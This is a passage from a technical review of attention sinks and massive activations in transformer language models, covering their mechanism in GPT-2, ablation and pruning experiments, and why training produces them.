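A constant key attracts attention only if the queries of other tokens point towards it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that heads differ in whether this happens. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to the keys of other tokens, so the sink gets the highest logit on almost any text. In other heads, the queries lie about equally close to both kinds of key, or closer to the ordinary ones, and attention depends on what the tokens are.

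The size of the advantage needed follows from the softmax formula. Suppose $n$ other tokens all have the same logit and the sink's logit is higher by $g$. The sink's share of attention is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-g}}$$

To get 90% of the attention, the sink's score before the softmax must be 6.8 higher than the scores of 100 other tokens, or 10.5 higher than those of 4,000 other tokens. A sink head can therefore keep most of its attention on the first token in a long text with a fairly small increase in this difference.

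There is little direct evidence for this geometry. Sun, Canziani and colleagues use t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions, to plot the queries and keys of one sink head and one other head. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances, and attention depends on dot products rather than distances, so the plots illustrate the idea more than they test it.

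Their training experiments test this better. If a head has to keep the sink's key apart from all the others, it should do so more easily with more dimensions. In models with 32 heads per layer, the sink rate rose from 4.1% with 8 dimensions per head to 46.0% with 128. The larger heads also made the models better overall, lowering perplexity from 11.3 to 10.1, so a second comparison kept the number of heads times their size at 4,096. The sink rate was 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions and 52.1% with 16 heads of 256 dimensions. This supports the claim that sinks need enough dimensions per head, although it does not show where the queries pointed in these models.

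An earlier account, Nicola Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), describes the signal by its effect on the output. Cancedda applied singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions with a strength for each, to the matrices that link the residual stream to the vocabulary. This orders the directions in the residual stream by how strongly they affect which word the model predicts. Cancedda calls signals in the directions that barely affect the prediction "dark". He found that attention sinks depend on signals in this dark part of the residual stream, and that removing large parts of the rest did little damage to predictions as long as the sinks survived.

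This would explain how a model can carry such a large signal without disturbing its predictions. Heads in later layers can read the dark directions through their query and key matrices, but those directions have almost no effect on the result of the output matrix. Cancedda attributes sinks to the great length of the first token's vector. But normalisation removes length before any head computes a key, so length can matter only indirectly, by making a few directions dominate the normalised vector, as in the example with 2,500 and −1,500.

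### GPT-2 as a fully traced case

It is unclear from LLaMA-type models why so many queries point the same way. The cause is easier to trace in GPT-2, where each head adds a learned constant vector, called a bias, to every query and another to every key. GPT-2's learned positional vectors, $p_i$ for position $i$, also give the model an explicit signal for the first position.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink through these parts in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 768. With $x_i$ for the vector of the token that attends, $x_j$ for the token that it attends to, and $b_Q$ and $b_K$ for the two biases, the score before scaling is

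$$q_i\cdot k_j = \underbrace{(W_Q^\top x_i)\cdot(W_K^\top x_j)}_{\text{content match}} + \underbrace{(W_Q^\top x_i)\cdot b_K}_{\text{same for every } j} + \underbrace{b_Q\cdot(W_K^\top x_j)}_{\Delta_j} + \underbrace{b_Q\cdot b_K}_{\text{constant}}$$

The two terms that contain $b_K$ add the same amount to every score in a row, so they cancel out in the softmax. Attention then depends only on the content match and on $\Delta_j$, the query-bias term. $\Delta_j$ shifts the score of token $j$ by the same amount whichever token is attending, so a large $\Delta_1$ makes every later token favour the first one.

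Ran-Milo and colleagues calculated $\Delta_j$ in every head of layers 4 to 11. They used 300 texts, 100 each of film reviews, maths problems and code, all cut to 40 tokens. The values for the first token were much larger than those for other positions and clearly separate from them.

The reason lies in the first layer's feed-forward block, or MLP. To isolate the position signal, Ran-Milo and colleagues fed the positional vector through the block by itself and added the original vector back:

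$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = \mathrm{MLP}^{(1)}(p_i) + p_i$$

They call the result the effective positional encoding. For the first position, nearly all of its 768 values are close to zero, but dimensions 138, 378 and 447 are more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. These are GPT-2's massive activations at the first token.

Large values in three dimensions raise $\Delta_1$ only if the heads respond to those dimensions. The query-bias term sums, over all dimensions $d$, the token's value in $d$ multiplied by $b_Q\cdot w_d$, where $w_d$ is the row of $W_K$ for dimension $d$. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that $b_Q\cdot w_d$ is unusually large for exactly the three massive dimensions. The key that $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ produces also points in nearly the same direction as the query bias in most heads, while the keys from other positions' encodings tend to point away from it.

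The calculation is a simplification because the real feed-forward block receives a mixture of word and position. Ran-Milo and colleagues checked it by running the block on real tokens with and without their positional vectors. At the first position, the difference between the two outputs had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with $\mathrm{EPE}_1$. When they included the first layer's attention and normalisation, the median fell to 0.76, so the approximation is less accurate for the whole layer.

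### Changing the circuit

Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed parts of the model while it was running and measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token, over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

| Change | Attention to first token | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
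| Replace the first positional vector with the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the effective encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw positional vectors at the same place | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the BOS embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip every feed-forward block | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all positional vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Set the key weights for dimensions 138, 378 and 447 to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% |
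| Set the key weights for three random dimensions to zero | 0.563 | 100% |

A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token about 0.034 in this test. Swapping the effective encodings reduces the first token's share to that level, and replacing the first positional vector reduces it further. Removing the BOS embedding makes almost no difference, so the sink in GPT-2 depends on position, not on which token is there.

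For the swap, the researchers took the output of the first feed-forward block at position 1 and replaced its component along $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ with one of equal length along $\mathrm{EPE}_2$. They did the reverse at position 2. This changes the signal's direction but not its strength. They report that the sink moves with the signal, although the table measures only what position 1 loses.

The control with raw positional vectors had almost no effect, which they take as evidence that later layers rely on the processed signal. This control is weaker than it looks because it exchanges only as much of the raw vector as the block's output contains, which may be very little.

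Their table describes each component as "necessary", which is too strong for the query bias. Without the bias, the first token still receives 0.251 of the attention, about seven times what it would get if attention were spread evenly. The content match must therefore favour the first token too. The three massive dimensions also explain only part of the sink, which keeps 65% of its strength when the key matrix ignores them. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that there are other contributors they have not identified.

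The results of skipping every feed-forward block or removing every positional vector are harder to interpret, because both changes put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Skipping all the blocks also doesn't show how much the first one contributes, and Ran-Milo and colleagues note that later blocks process the position signal in a similar but weaker way.

### Where GPT-2's queries point

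Ran-Milo and colleagues build on a 2025 analysis by Jack Dial that followed dimension 447 through the same model. Dial found that the dimension grows most in the feed-forward block of layer 2, so the first block seems to set the pattern and a later one to make it much larger. He then changed the first token's value in that dimension by 0.1 immediately after normalisation, a very small change because normalisation had reduced the value only from about 3,000 to about 30. From layer 4 to layer 11, raising the value increased attention to the first token in 99.9% of combinations of head and position, and lowering it had the opposite effect.

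The test shows which way attention moves, but not how much of the sink comes from dimension 447. Dial's plots of the queries show why the direction of movement is so consistent. In each head, he rotated the space of queries and keys so that the key weights for dimension 447 lay along one axis. From layer 4 onwards, almost every query had a positive component along that axis, and a longer prompt gave similar results. The keys of later tokens nearly all had a negative component.

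In the middle layers, the first token's key was also much shorter than other tokens' keys, so the token's high score comes from the key's direction rather than its length.

Head 0 in layer 7 seemed to be an exception, because most of its queries had a negative dot product with the first token's full key. The dot product became negative only when Dial included the key bias. The four-term expansion resolves this apparent exception, because the key bias adds the same amount to every token's score and so has no effect on attention.

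Dial also found that the residual-stream vectors of different tokens are surprisingly similar, with cosines above 0.5. Random vectors of this width would have cosines of about 0.04. This probably explains much of the attention that remains when the query bias is zero. If $m$ is the part that all tokens share, each query contains

$$W_Q^\top x_i = W_Q^\top m + W_Q^\top (x_i - m)$$

and $W_Q^\top m$ is the same for every token, just like a bias. A model with no query bias could use this term instead. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, which have no query bias, Dial found the same tendency for attention to the first token to rise with its massive activation.

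### How general the GPT-2 circuit is

Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single component of the circuit is necessary, because each is missing from some architecture that still has sinks. LLaMA2-7B has no query bias, yet nearly all its heads are sink heads. Gu and colleagues found sinks in models without positional encodings. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with attention layers in place of all its feed-forward blocks. Its sink rate was 73.9%, compared with 46.0% for the standard design.

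These results show that none of the three parts is individually required for a model to develop a sink during training. In a trained GPT-2, however, changing these parts weakens the sink. The results also come from different models, each of which had another way to mark the first token or align its queries.

Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that sinks arise through distinct circuits in different architectures, but they traced only GPT-2. The weights involved differ, though the steps may be more alike. In both GPT-2 and LLaMA, something gives the first token a distinctive vector, the key matrix turns it into a nearly constant key, and the queries share a component that points towards that key. In GPT-2, this shared component comes partly from the query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that a constant feature read through $W_Q$ could replace a missing bias, and the shared vector $m$ would provide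 such a feature. No one has traced LLaMA's heads in the same detail, so it is not yet known whether they work this way.

Because of this difference, a method that weakens the sink in one trained model may not work in another. Setting the query bias to zero halves the sink in GPT-2 but cannot affect LLaMA2-7B, which has no query bias. Clamping the three largest massive dimensions throughout the network nearly eliminated the sink in Llama-3-8B but left GPT-2's intact (Li, 2026, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*).

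Normalisation may explain why this result differs from the drop from 0.563 to 0.367 that Ran-Milo and colleagues found when they zeroed the key weights for the same three dimensions in GPT-2. Clamping the massive values before normalisation makes the vector much shorter, so rescaling enlarges the remaining dimensions, which can still mark the token as first. Zeroing the key weights takes effect after normalisation, when those other dimensions are already tiny, so the head has little else to identify the token by.

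## What do sinks and massive activations do in a trained model?

The GPT-2 experiments changed the parts of a sink and measured the effect on attention. To find out what sinks and massive activations contribute to a model, researchers have to change them and measure the effect on its predictions.

### A constant that the model depends on

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B up to the output of layer 2, where its massive activations first appear. They replaced those values, of which there are at most four, with zeros in one version and with each value's average over 100 texts in another, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They did the same to LLaMA2-13B at layer 4. They then measured perplexity on three text collections and average accuracy on five question-answering tests, without giving the models any worked examples.

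| Model | Change | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| | Set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Both models stop working when their massive activations are set to zero. An accuracy of 37% is about what guessing would give, since three of the five tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no damage.

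The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. In the earlier example of a vector with values of 2,500 and −1,500, if those two are removed, the other 4,094 values come out of normalisation about 230 times larger. Later heads then receive a vector at the first position unlike any they received there in training, and this alone could cause much of the collapse.

The averages show that the models depend on the large values being present but not on how those values vary from text to text. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as biases.

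The values vary a little. In LLaMA2-7B, the standard deviation of each of the two largest values is 5.5% of its average, and in LLaMA2-13B it is about 1% for both. We would expect the two percentages within each model to match if the amplifying block fixes the ratio between the values. Normalisation would then remove most of the variation before later heads receive it.

Some models start every text with BOS, which guarantees that this token's massive activations are constant. BOS can attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer depends only on the model's weights, and replacing its massive activations with their averages changes nothing. Testing whether massive activations are constant therefore requires a first token that varies or a delimiter later in the text.

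The LLaMA2 measurements do test this. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token carries massive activations, and their standard deviation was 14.6 rather than zero, so the first tokens must have differed. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop carries them too, although it can attend to all the tokens before it.

Image models provide another test. A vision transformer treats patches of a picture as tokens. It has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. Some versions of the image model DINOv2 also have registers, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the picture. The researchers who introduced registers suggested that they gather information about the whole image.

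Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in the largest of these models the massive activations sit on a single register. They replaced every register's vector, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Image classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four model sizes, and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. The models therefore didn't need the registers to hold information about a particular image to classify it.

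### How the constant reaches other tokens

A constant stored on one token affects the others through attention. For a set $S$ of sink tokens, the output of a head at token $i$ splits into two sums:

$$o_i = \sum_{j\in S} A_{i,j}\,v_j + \sum_{j\notin S} A_{i,j}\,v_j$$

Sun, Chen and colleagues computed both sums in LLaMA2-7B for the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where $S$ contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum was nearly identical for every attending token and similar on other texts. The attention block therefore adds nearly the same vector to every token, although its weights contain no such constant. They call this an implicit attention bias.

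The sink's value vector is nearly constant for the same reason its key is. Its contribution to the attention output also depends on the sink's share of attention, so the contribution is nearly constant only when that share is too.

For a single sink with value vector $v_s$ and attention share $p$, the output can be written as

$$o = v_s + (1-p)(\bar v - v_s)$$

where $\bar v$ is the average value vector of the other tokens, weighted by the attention they receive. The first term doesn't depend on the text. Everything that does depend on it sits in the second term, which shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches one. The sink therefore works as a dimmer on the head's text-dependent output, whatever the size of $v_s$. If $v_s$ is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing at all.

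### How a sink switches a head off

Suppose a head can attend to a sink and 99 other tokens, and that none of the other tokens is relevant, so all 99 have a logit of zero. As in the earlier calculation, the sink then needs a logit of about 6.8 to receive 90% of the attention.

Now suppose one of the 99 tokens is what the head responds to, and its logit is 8.8, which is 2 above the sink's. Its share of attention is

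$$\frac{e^{8.8}}{e^{8.8}+e^{6.8}+98}\approx\frac{6634}{7630}\approx 0.87$$

The head's output therefore grows when a match appears. Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1 and the sink's has length 0.1. Before the match, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.09. The other tokens share a tenth of the attention, and their contributions largely cancel if their values point in different directions. After the match, the matching token alone contributes a vector of length 0.87.

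The sink's logit sets the threshold a match has to exceed. The table shows how much attention the matching token would receive with and without the sink.

| Logit of the matching token | Share with the sink | Share without the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no match) | 0.1% | 1% |
| 4.8 | 11% | 55% |
| 6.8 | 47% | 90% |
| 8.8 | 87% | 99% |

The sink suppresses the head's output when a match is weak or absent. Without it, a weak match with a logit of 4.8 would take more than half of the attention, and with no match, the head would add the average of all 99 tokens' values to the residual stream.

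### Heads that switch on and off

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained a very small model in which this switch is easy to see. It has one layer, with a single attention head and a feed-forward block. The training data are artificial sequences with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, mostly single characters, and each sequence begins with BOS. After most characters, the next one is drawn from a table of probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. The exceptions are three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), each of which is followed by a copy of the character just before it. The paper calls this task Bigram-Backcopy.

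The feed-forward block can learn the table, because the next character depends only on the current one. It can't learn to copy, because it never receives earlier tokens. In the trained model, trigger tokens attend to the character before them, and all other tokens attend to BOS, which has the smallest value vector in the sequence. Guo and colleagues then removed each part in turn:

- With the head zeroed, predictions after ordinary characters were unaffected, but copying became worse than random guessing.
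- With the feed-forward block zeroed, copying remained much better than guessing, but the other predictions fell to nearly random.

An attention head can be active on trigger tokens and dormant on others, so it can be essential for one token and irrelevant for the next.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA2-7B, in head 25 of layer 16 (counting both from zero). This head attends to the sink on Wikipedia text and to other tokens on GitHub code. Zeroing it made the model clearly worse at predicting code but had little effect on its predictions for Wikipedia text. They chose this head because its trigger is easy to describe, and they report many others whose behaviour depends on the input in less obvious ways.

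Guo and colleagues also measured how steady the threshold is in OLMo-7B, an open model whose first token acts as a sink even though it has no BOS token. They added 128 random tokens, one at a time, to the end of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and recorded the logits in layer 24. The logits for the first token and the full stop varied much less than those for the other tokens, so in this test the threshold was roughly the same whichever token was attending. Because the surrounding text was always the same, the test doesn't show whether context can move the threshold.

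In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In their example, BOS has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest. They compare the head to an if-else statement and call its default state an "approximate no-op". They also think that sinks limit how much tokens mix with one another.

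This head is in the first layer, so it runs before any feed-forward block, and its sink can't depend on a massive activation that such a block injects. The switch therefore needs a recognisable token with a small value vector, but not the amplifier found in LLaMA models.

If Clark and colleagues are right that BERT's heads use the separator token as a no-op, a model can switch off a head without a causal mask. The separator can attend to the whole text, whereas the first token in GPT-2 or LLaMA can attend only to itself, so being a special token would be enough for the separator to serve as a no-op.

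Some feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 effectively turn attention heads on or off. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found that these neurons control how strongly a head attends to the first token, which changes the length of the head's output. Guo and colleagues call them attention deactivation neurons.

The first token can't receive information from later ones, so a neuron that is active at a later token can change that token's attention to the sink only through its query. In the example with 99 tokens, suppose such a neuron raises the sink's logit by 4, from 6.8 to 10.8. The matching token's share then drops from 87% to 12%, even though the match is as good as before. Context could therefore move the threshold, and a head can be inactive because of something another component computed.

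### How many heads a model can lose

If dormant heads add almost nothing, removing them should do little harm. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues tested this on 14 Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They zeroed the heads whose scores passed a threshold and checked the model's answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They scored every head anew for each input, so a head removed for one question could stay in for the next.

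They compared 12 ways of scoring heads. One is the familiar average attention to the first token. Another, which worked best overall, is the average length of the head's output, divided by the average for all heads in the same layer:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\lVert o_i^{h}\rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\lVert o_i^{h'}\rVert}$$

Selecting heads by the best score for each model allowed an average of 12.2% of heads to be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Selecting them by first-token attention allowed only 4.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 17.1% and 8.6%, and in the instruction-trained OLMo-2-7B they were 19.5% and 1.5%. First-token attention did slightly better in three of the 14 models.

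The gap between 12.2% and 4.6% is somewhat inflated, because the larger figure uses the best of 11 scores for each model, while the smaller one uses a single score throughout. The OLMo-2 result is also weaker evidence against the first-token attention score than it looks. To label 15% of that model's heads as inactive on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the first-token threshold to 0.077, far below the usual sink threshold of 0.3. The test therefore mostly shows that the score fails when a model has few strong sinks at the first token.

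Even so, the results suggest that not all sink heads are dormant. By the usual measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B are sink heads, but the closely related Llama-3.1-8B tolerates losing at most about 17% of its heads. Some sink heads give a third of their attention to the first token and do useful work with the rest. Others are dormant on most tokens but matter on a few, which an average over the whole text hides.

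These experiments also zeroed the heads instead of replacing their outputs with averages, so they probably underestimate the share of heads that contribute no information specific to the text.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads permanently. They began by zeroing one head at a time in three models and measuring accuracy on MMLU. Removing a head with high attention to BOS left accuracy close to the original, while removing one with low attention to BOS sometimes lowered it. This is weak evidence that any one head is redundant, because the Llama and Qwen models each have more than 1,000 heads and removing a single one usually does little harm.

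They next ranked all heads by their attention to BOS on MMLU questions and removed the highest-ranked ones together, except those in the first and last layers. With 12.5% of its heads removed, Qwen3-4B averaged 64.3% on eight multiple-choice tests, down from 64.9%. The same amount of pruning had very different effects when the models had to write out their answers. The table below gives the percentage correct before and after pruning on school maths problems (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and factual questions (TriviaQA).

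| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 | 60.5 → 58.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.5 → 66.7 | 42.7 → 40.2 | 74.7 → 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 70.4 → 63.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 | 44.2 → 37.6 |

Qwen3-4B lost less than one point on multiple choice and 54 points on maths. The active-dormant pattern could explain the difference, because Sok and colleagues selected heads that attend to BOS on exam questions, and some of those heads may be active during calculations. But errors also have more chances to build up in a written solution than in a choice between four letters, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

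Heavier pruning did more damage. Removing 25% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads lowered its MMLU score from 65.3% to 52.4% and raised its perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55. Sok and colleagues limit their claim to light and moderate pruning. Their method still beat two standard alternatives on most tests, so attention to BOS helps identify heads that matter less. Their description of sink heads as "dumping grounds" for surplus attention goes beyond this finding, because a head can serve that role on one kind of text and do necessary work on another.

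### Are sinks reference points?

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, argue that a sink is a reference point, like the origin of a map, that gives the model a stable way to relate tokens to one another. They reject the idea that sinks merely absorb spare attention. They suggest that in "The cat chased the mouse", "mouse" attends to BOS so that the model can compare it with "cat" through this shared point.

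They describe three arrangements and attribute them mainly to how each model encodes position:

- LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma have a centralised frame, with the first token as the only origin.
- Qwen2.5 and Phi-2 have a distributed frame, where several tokens, such as commas, each receive 10–15% of the attention.
- BERT and XLM-RoBERTa have a bidirectional frame, with early layers attending to the start of the text and later layers to the end.

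The example with "mouse" and "cat" has a problem in models with a causal mask. BOS can't receive anything from "cat", and its vector is the same in every text, so attending to it reveals nothing about how "mouse" and "cat" are related. If a head adds the same vector $c$ to both tokens, the difference between them does not change:

$$(h_i + c) - (h_j + c) = h_i - h_j$$

Adding $c$ does change the angle between the two vectors, and attention depends on angles. A shared vector could also help queries point towards the sink's key, as the common component in GPT-2's residual stream appears to do. A sink could help organise the space in this weaker sense, but this is a version of the implicit attention bias rather than an alternative to it.

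Ruscio and colleagues also argue that the first token has a built-in advantage in models with rotary position embeddings, because it is at position zero and its key is not rotated. But rotary scores depend only on the distance between two tokens:

$$(R_i q)\cdot(R_j k) = q\cdot R_{j-i}\,k$$

Here $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$. Renumbering the tokens to start at 500 would leave every score unchanged, so the missing rotation gives no advantage. In Li and colleagues' masking experiment, the token at index 10 became a sink even though its key was rotated.

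The evidence for reference frames comes from measurements of attention maps and internal vectors on short sentences about science. For example, Ruscio and colleagues treat attention maps as networks and count their loops, and they calculate how much an attention distribution changes when they remove the sinks. These measurements show that architectures differ in where attention concentrates, but they don't include the model's predictions, so they can't show whether sinks act as a coordinate system or an off switch. Removing the largest entries from an attention map will change it considerably under either account.

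Some of the results also fit the three types poorly. Qwen2.5-7B is the main example of a distributed frame, but it averages only 1.23 reference tokens, compared with 1.00 in Llama-3.2-3B. Mistral-7B is in the centralised group, although it has massive activations on delimiters in the middle of a text.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the measure of how much the reference token steers other tokens' vectors falls from 0.97 in the first layer to about 0.5 in the middle and last layers. If sinks worked by orienting other tokens, we would expect this influence to be strongest where sinks are well established, which in LLaMA2-7B is after the first two layers.

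The account does predict that training a model with a different position encoding should change the kind of sink it forms. Ruscio and colleagues compared existing models that also differ in training data and other parts of their design, so their results can't isolate the effect of position encoding.

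## Why does training produce attention sinks?

A sink lets a head contribute almost nothing when it finds no match. That alone doesn't explain why training produces sinks in nearly every model, and researchers have proposed several competing reasons. One is that the sink is a null position for heads with nothing to attend to, and another is that the model uses it to store information for later. Attention maps alone can't distinguish between these explanations. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that both predict the same measurable signature. Changing how a model is trained and then counting its sinks gives better evidence.

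### When sinks appear

Gu and colleagues did this with small LLaMA-style models of 10 layers, 8 heads per layer and about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained each one for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. After training, the standard version had a sink rate of 18.2%, far below the 92% of LLaMA2-7B, so the useful comparisons are between the small models.

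In training runs by Gu and colleagues, attention sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and grew stronger as training went on. A smaller learning rate delayed the sinks and left fewer at the end, even when the models trained for more steps to compensate. When the researchers cut the training data in stages, down to 50 million tokens, and kept the number of steps the same, the sinks disappeared. A further check ruled out overfitting as the cause.

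Increasing weight decay raised the sink rate up to a point. The rate was 15.2% without weight decay, 18.2% at the standard setting of 0.1 and 41.1% at 0.5, where the model was slightly worse at predicting text. At 5.0 the model barely learned and had almost no sinks.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a similar pattern at a much larger scale, in their seven-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Their sink rate counts a head if any token in the first half of a 64-token text exceeds the 0.3 threshold, whereas the usual rate is based on only the first token.

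| Learning rate | Perplexity | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% |
| 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% |
| 0.0003 (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% |
| 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% |

The sink rate is highest where perplexity is lowest. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion raised the sink rate to 63.3% and lowered perplexity to 9.5. Larger heads also improved the model and raised the sink rate from 4.1% to 46.0%. The number of heads mattered less, since with 128 dimensions per head, the sink rate was 37.1% with 8 heads per layer and 46.0% with 32.

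Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the sink rate a proxy for healthy optimisation, but one of their results doesn't fit. When they held the learning rate constant instead of lowering it gradually, as is standard, the sink rate rose to 56.8% while perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7. Still, a model clearly learns sinks as it gets better at predicting text, rather than starting with them in its random initial weights.

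### The attention budget

The oldest explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when no token is relevant to that head. If this causes sinks, they should disappear when the weights no longer have to sum to one.

Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. To compare these models with ordinary ones, they rescaled the resulting weights to sum to one before computing the sink rate.

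| Attention function | Weights sum to one during training | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, normalised | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in normalisation. Sinks came back when the weights had to sum to one, so the exponential function in softmax does not produce them. The result held in models with one billion parameters, where sigmoid attention cut the sink rate from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. The sigmoid models also had no massive activations.

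Another experiment kept softmax but gave each head an extra learned key, with a value vector of zero, where it could put spare attention. The extra key became a sink in 73% of heads, the first token was a sink in none, and the model predicted text just as well. When the extra key's value was a fixed vector of length 20 instead of zero, only 1.5% of heads used the key as a sink and 25.9% used the first token.

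This suggests that heads need somewhere to put attention where it adds little to their output. Gu and colleagues suspect that a large constant value is hard for the rest of the model to cancel. The jump from 18% to 73% also suggests that many more heads in these small models would use a sink if one came ready-made. Turning the first token into a sink takes training, which may be why poorly trained models have so few sinks.

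### A task that requires a sink

These experiments show that sinks accompany normalised attention in practice, but training might favour them over other solutions that work equally well. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that one kind of task can't be solved without sinks, at least by a single head.

The task is a stripped-down version of a head that switches on and off. Each text starts with BOS, followed by tokens whose vectors contain random numbers. One of them, at a random position $j$, carries a mark that makes it the trigger. At the trigger the model must output the average of all the token vectors so far, leaving out BOS, and everywhere else it must output zero:

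$$y_j = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k, \qquad y_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

The theorem covers a single softmax attention head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every head whose worst error on the task is below $\eta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the texts,

$$A_{i,1} \geq 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \neq j$$

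An attention head that does the task almost perfectly must put almost all of its attention on the BOS token at every position except the trigger.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. BOS can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its value vector must be close to zero.
2. Suppose the head gives some ordinary token a fixed share of its attention at a position where the output must be zero. Ran-Milo shows, by looking at very short texts, that this token's value vector must then be close to zero as well.
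3. If this happens often enough, there are two ordinary tokens that differ clearly in one coordinate and both have value vectors close to zero.
4. At a trigger, the head's output is then nearly the same whichever of the two tokens came before, although the correct averages differ. The head therefore fails the task.

The argument extends beyond softmax to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant and where adding a token never raises the weight on the others. Ran-Milo also gives an exact solution with no attention on BOS, using ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't normalise. The head's scores are positive at the trigger and zero everywhere else. In experiments with 16-token texts, trained softmax heads put nearly all their attention on BOS at positions other than the trigger, while ReLU heads put almost none there.

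The theorem is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention, while other heads had clear sinks.

The theorems cover only models with one head per layer. With two heads in a layer, the task can be solved without a sink at ordinary positions. Both heads average the ordinary tokens at every position, but with opposite signs, so their outputs cancel. At the trigger, which occurs once per text, the second head attends to BOS instead, leaving only the first head's average. This solution needs two heads where a sink needs one, and the small multi-head models that Ran-Milo trained still developed strong sinks. In a real model with many heads per layer, sinks may therefore be the most efficient way for a head to output almost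 nothing, without being strictly necessary.

### Why the first token

The attention budget explains why heads need a sink but not which token becomes one. Gu and colleagues found that they could move the sink by changing the training data or the loss:

- When they replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, the sink stayed there and grew stronger, at 27.0%.
- When they replaced the first two tokens, the sink mostly moved to the second, with 14.1% of heads against 2.0% for the first. Replacing only the second token left the sink on the first.
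- When they put the same token in second or third place in every text, that token became the sink.
- When they let the first five tokens attend to each other freely and left them out of the loss, the sink appeared among those five instead of always on the first. The massive activation moved with it.

Sinks tend strongly to form at the first position, but they can form elsewhere. They also form without position encodings, which tell the model where each token is. Models without any position encoding had a sink rate of 20.4%, slightly higher than the 18.2% for models with the rotary embeddings used in LLaMA.

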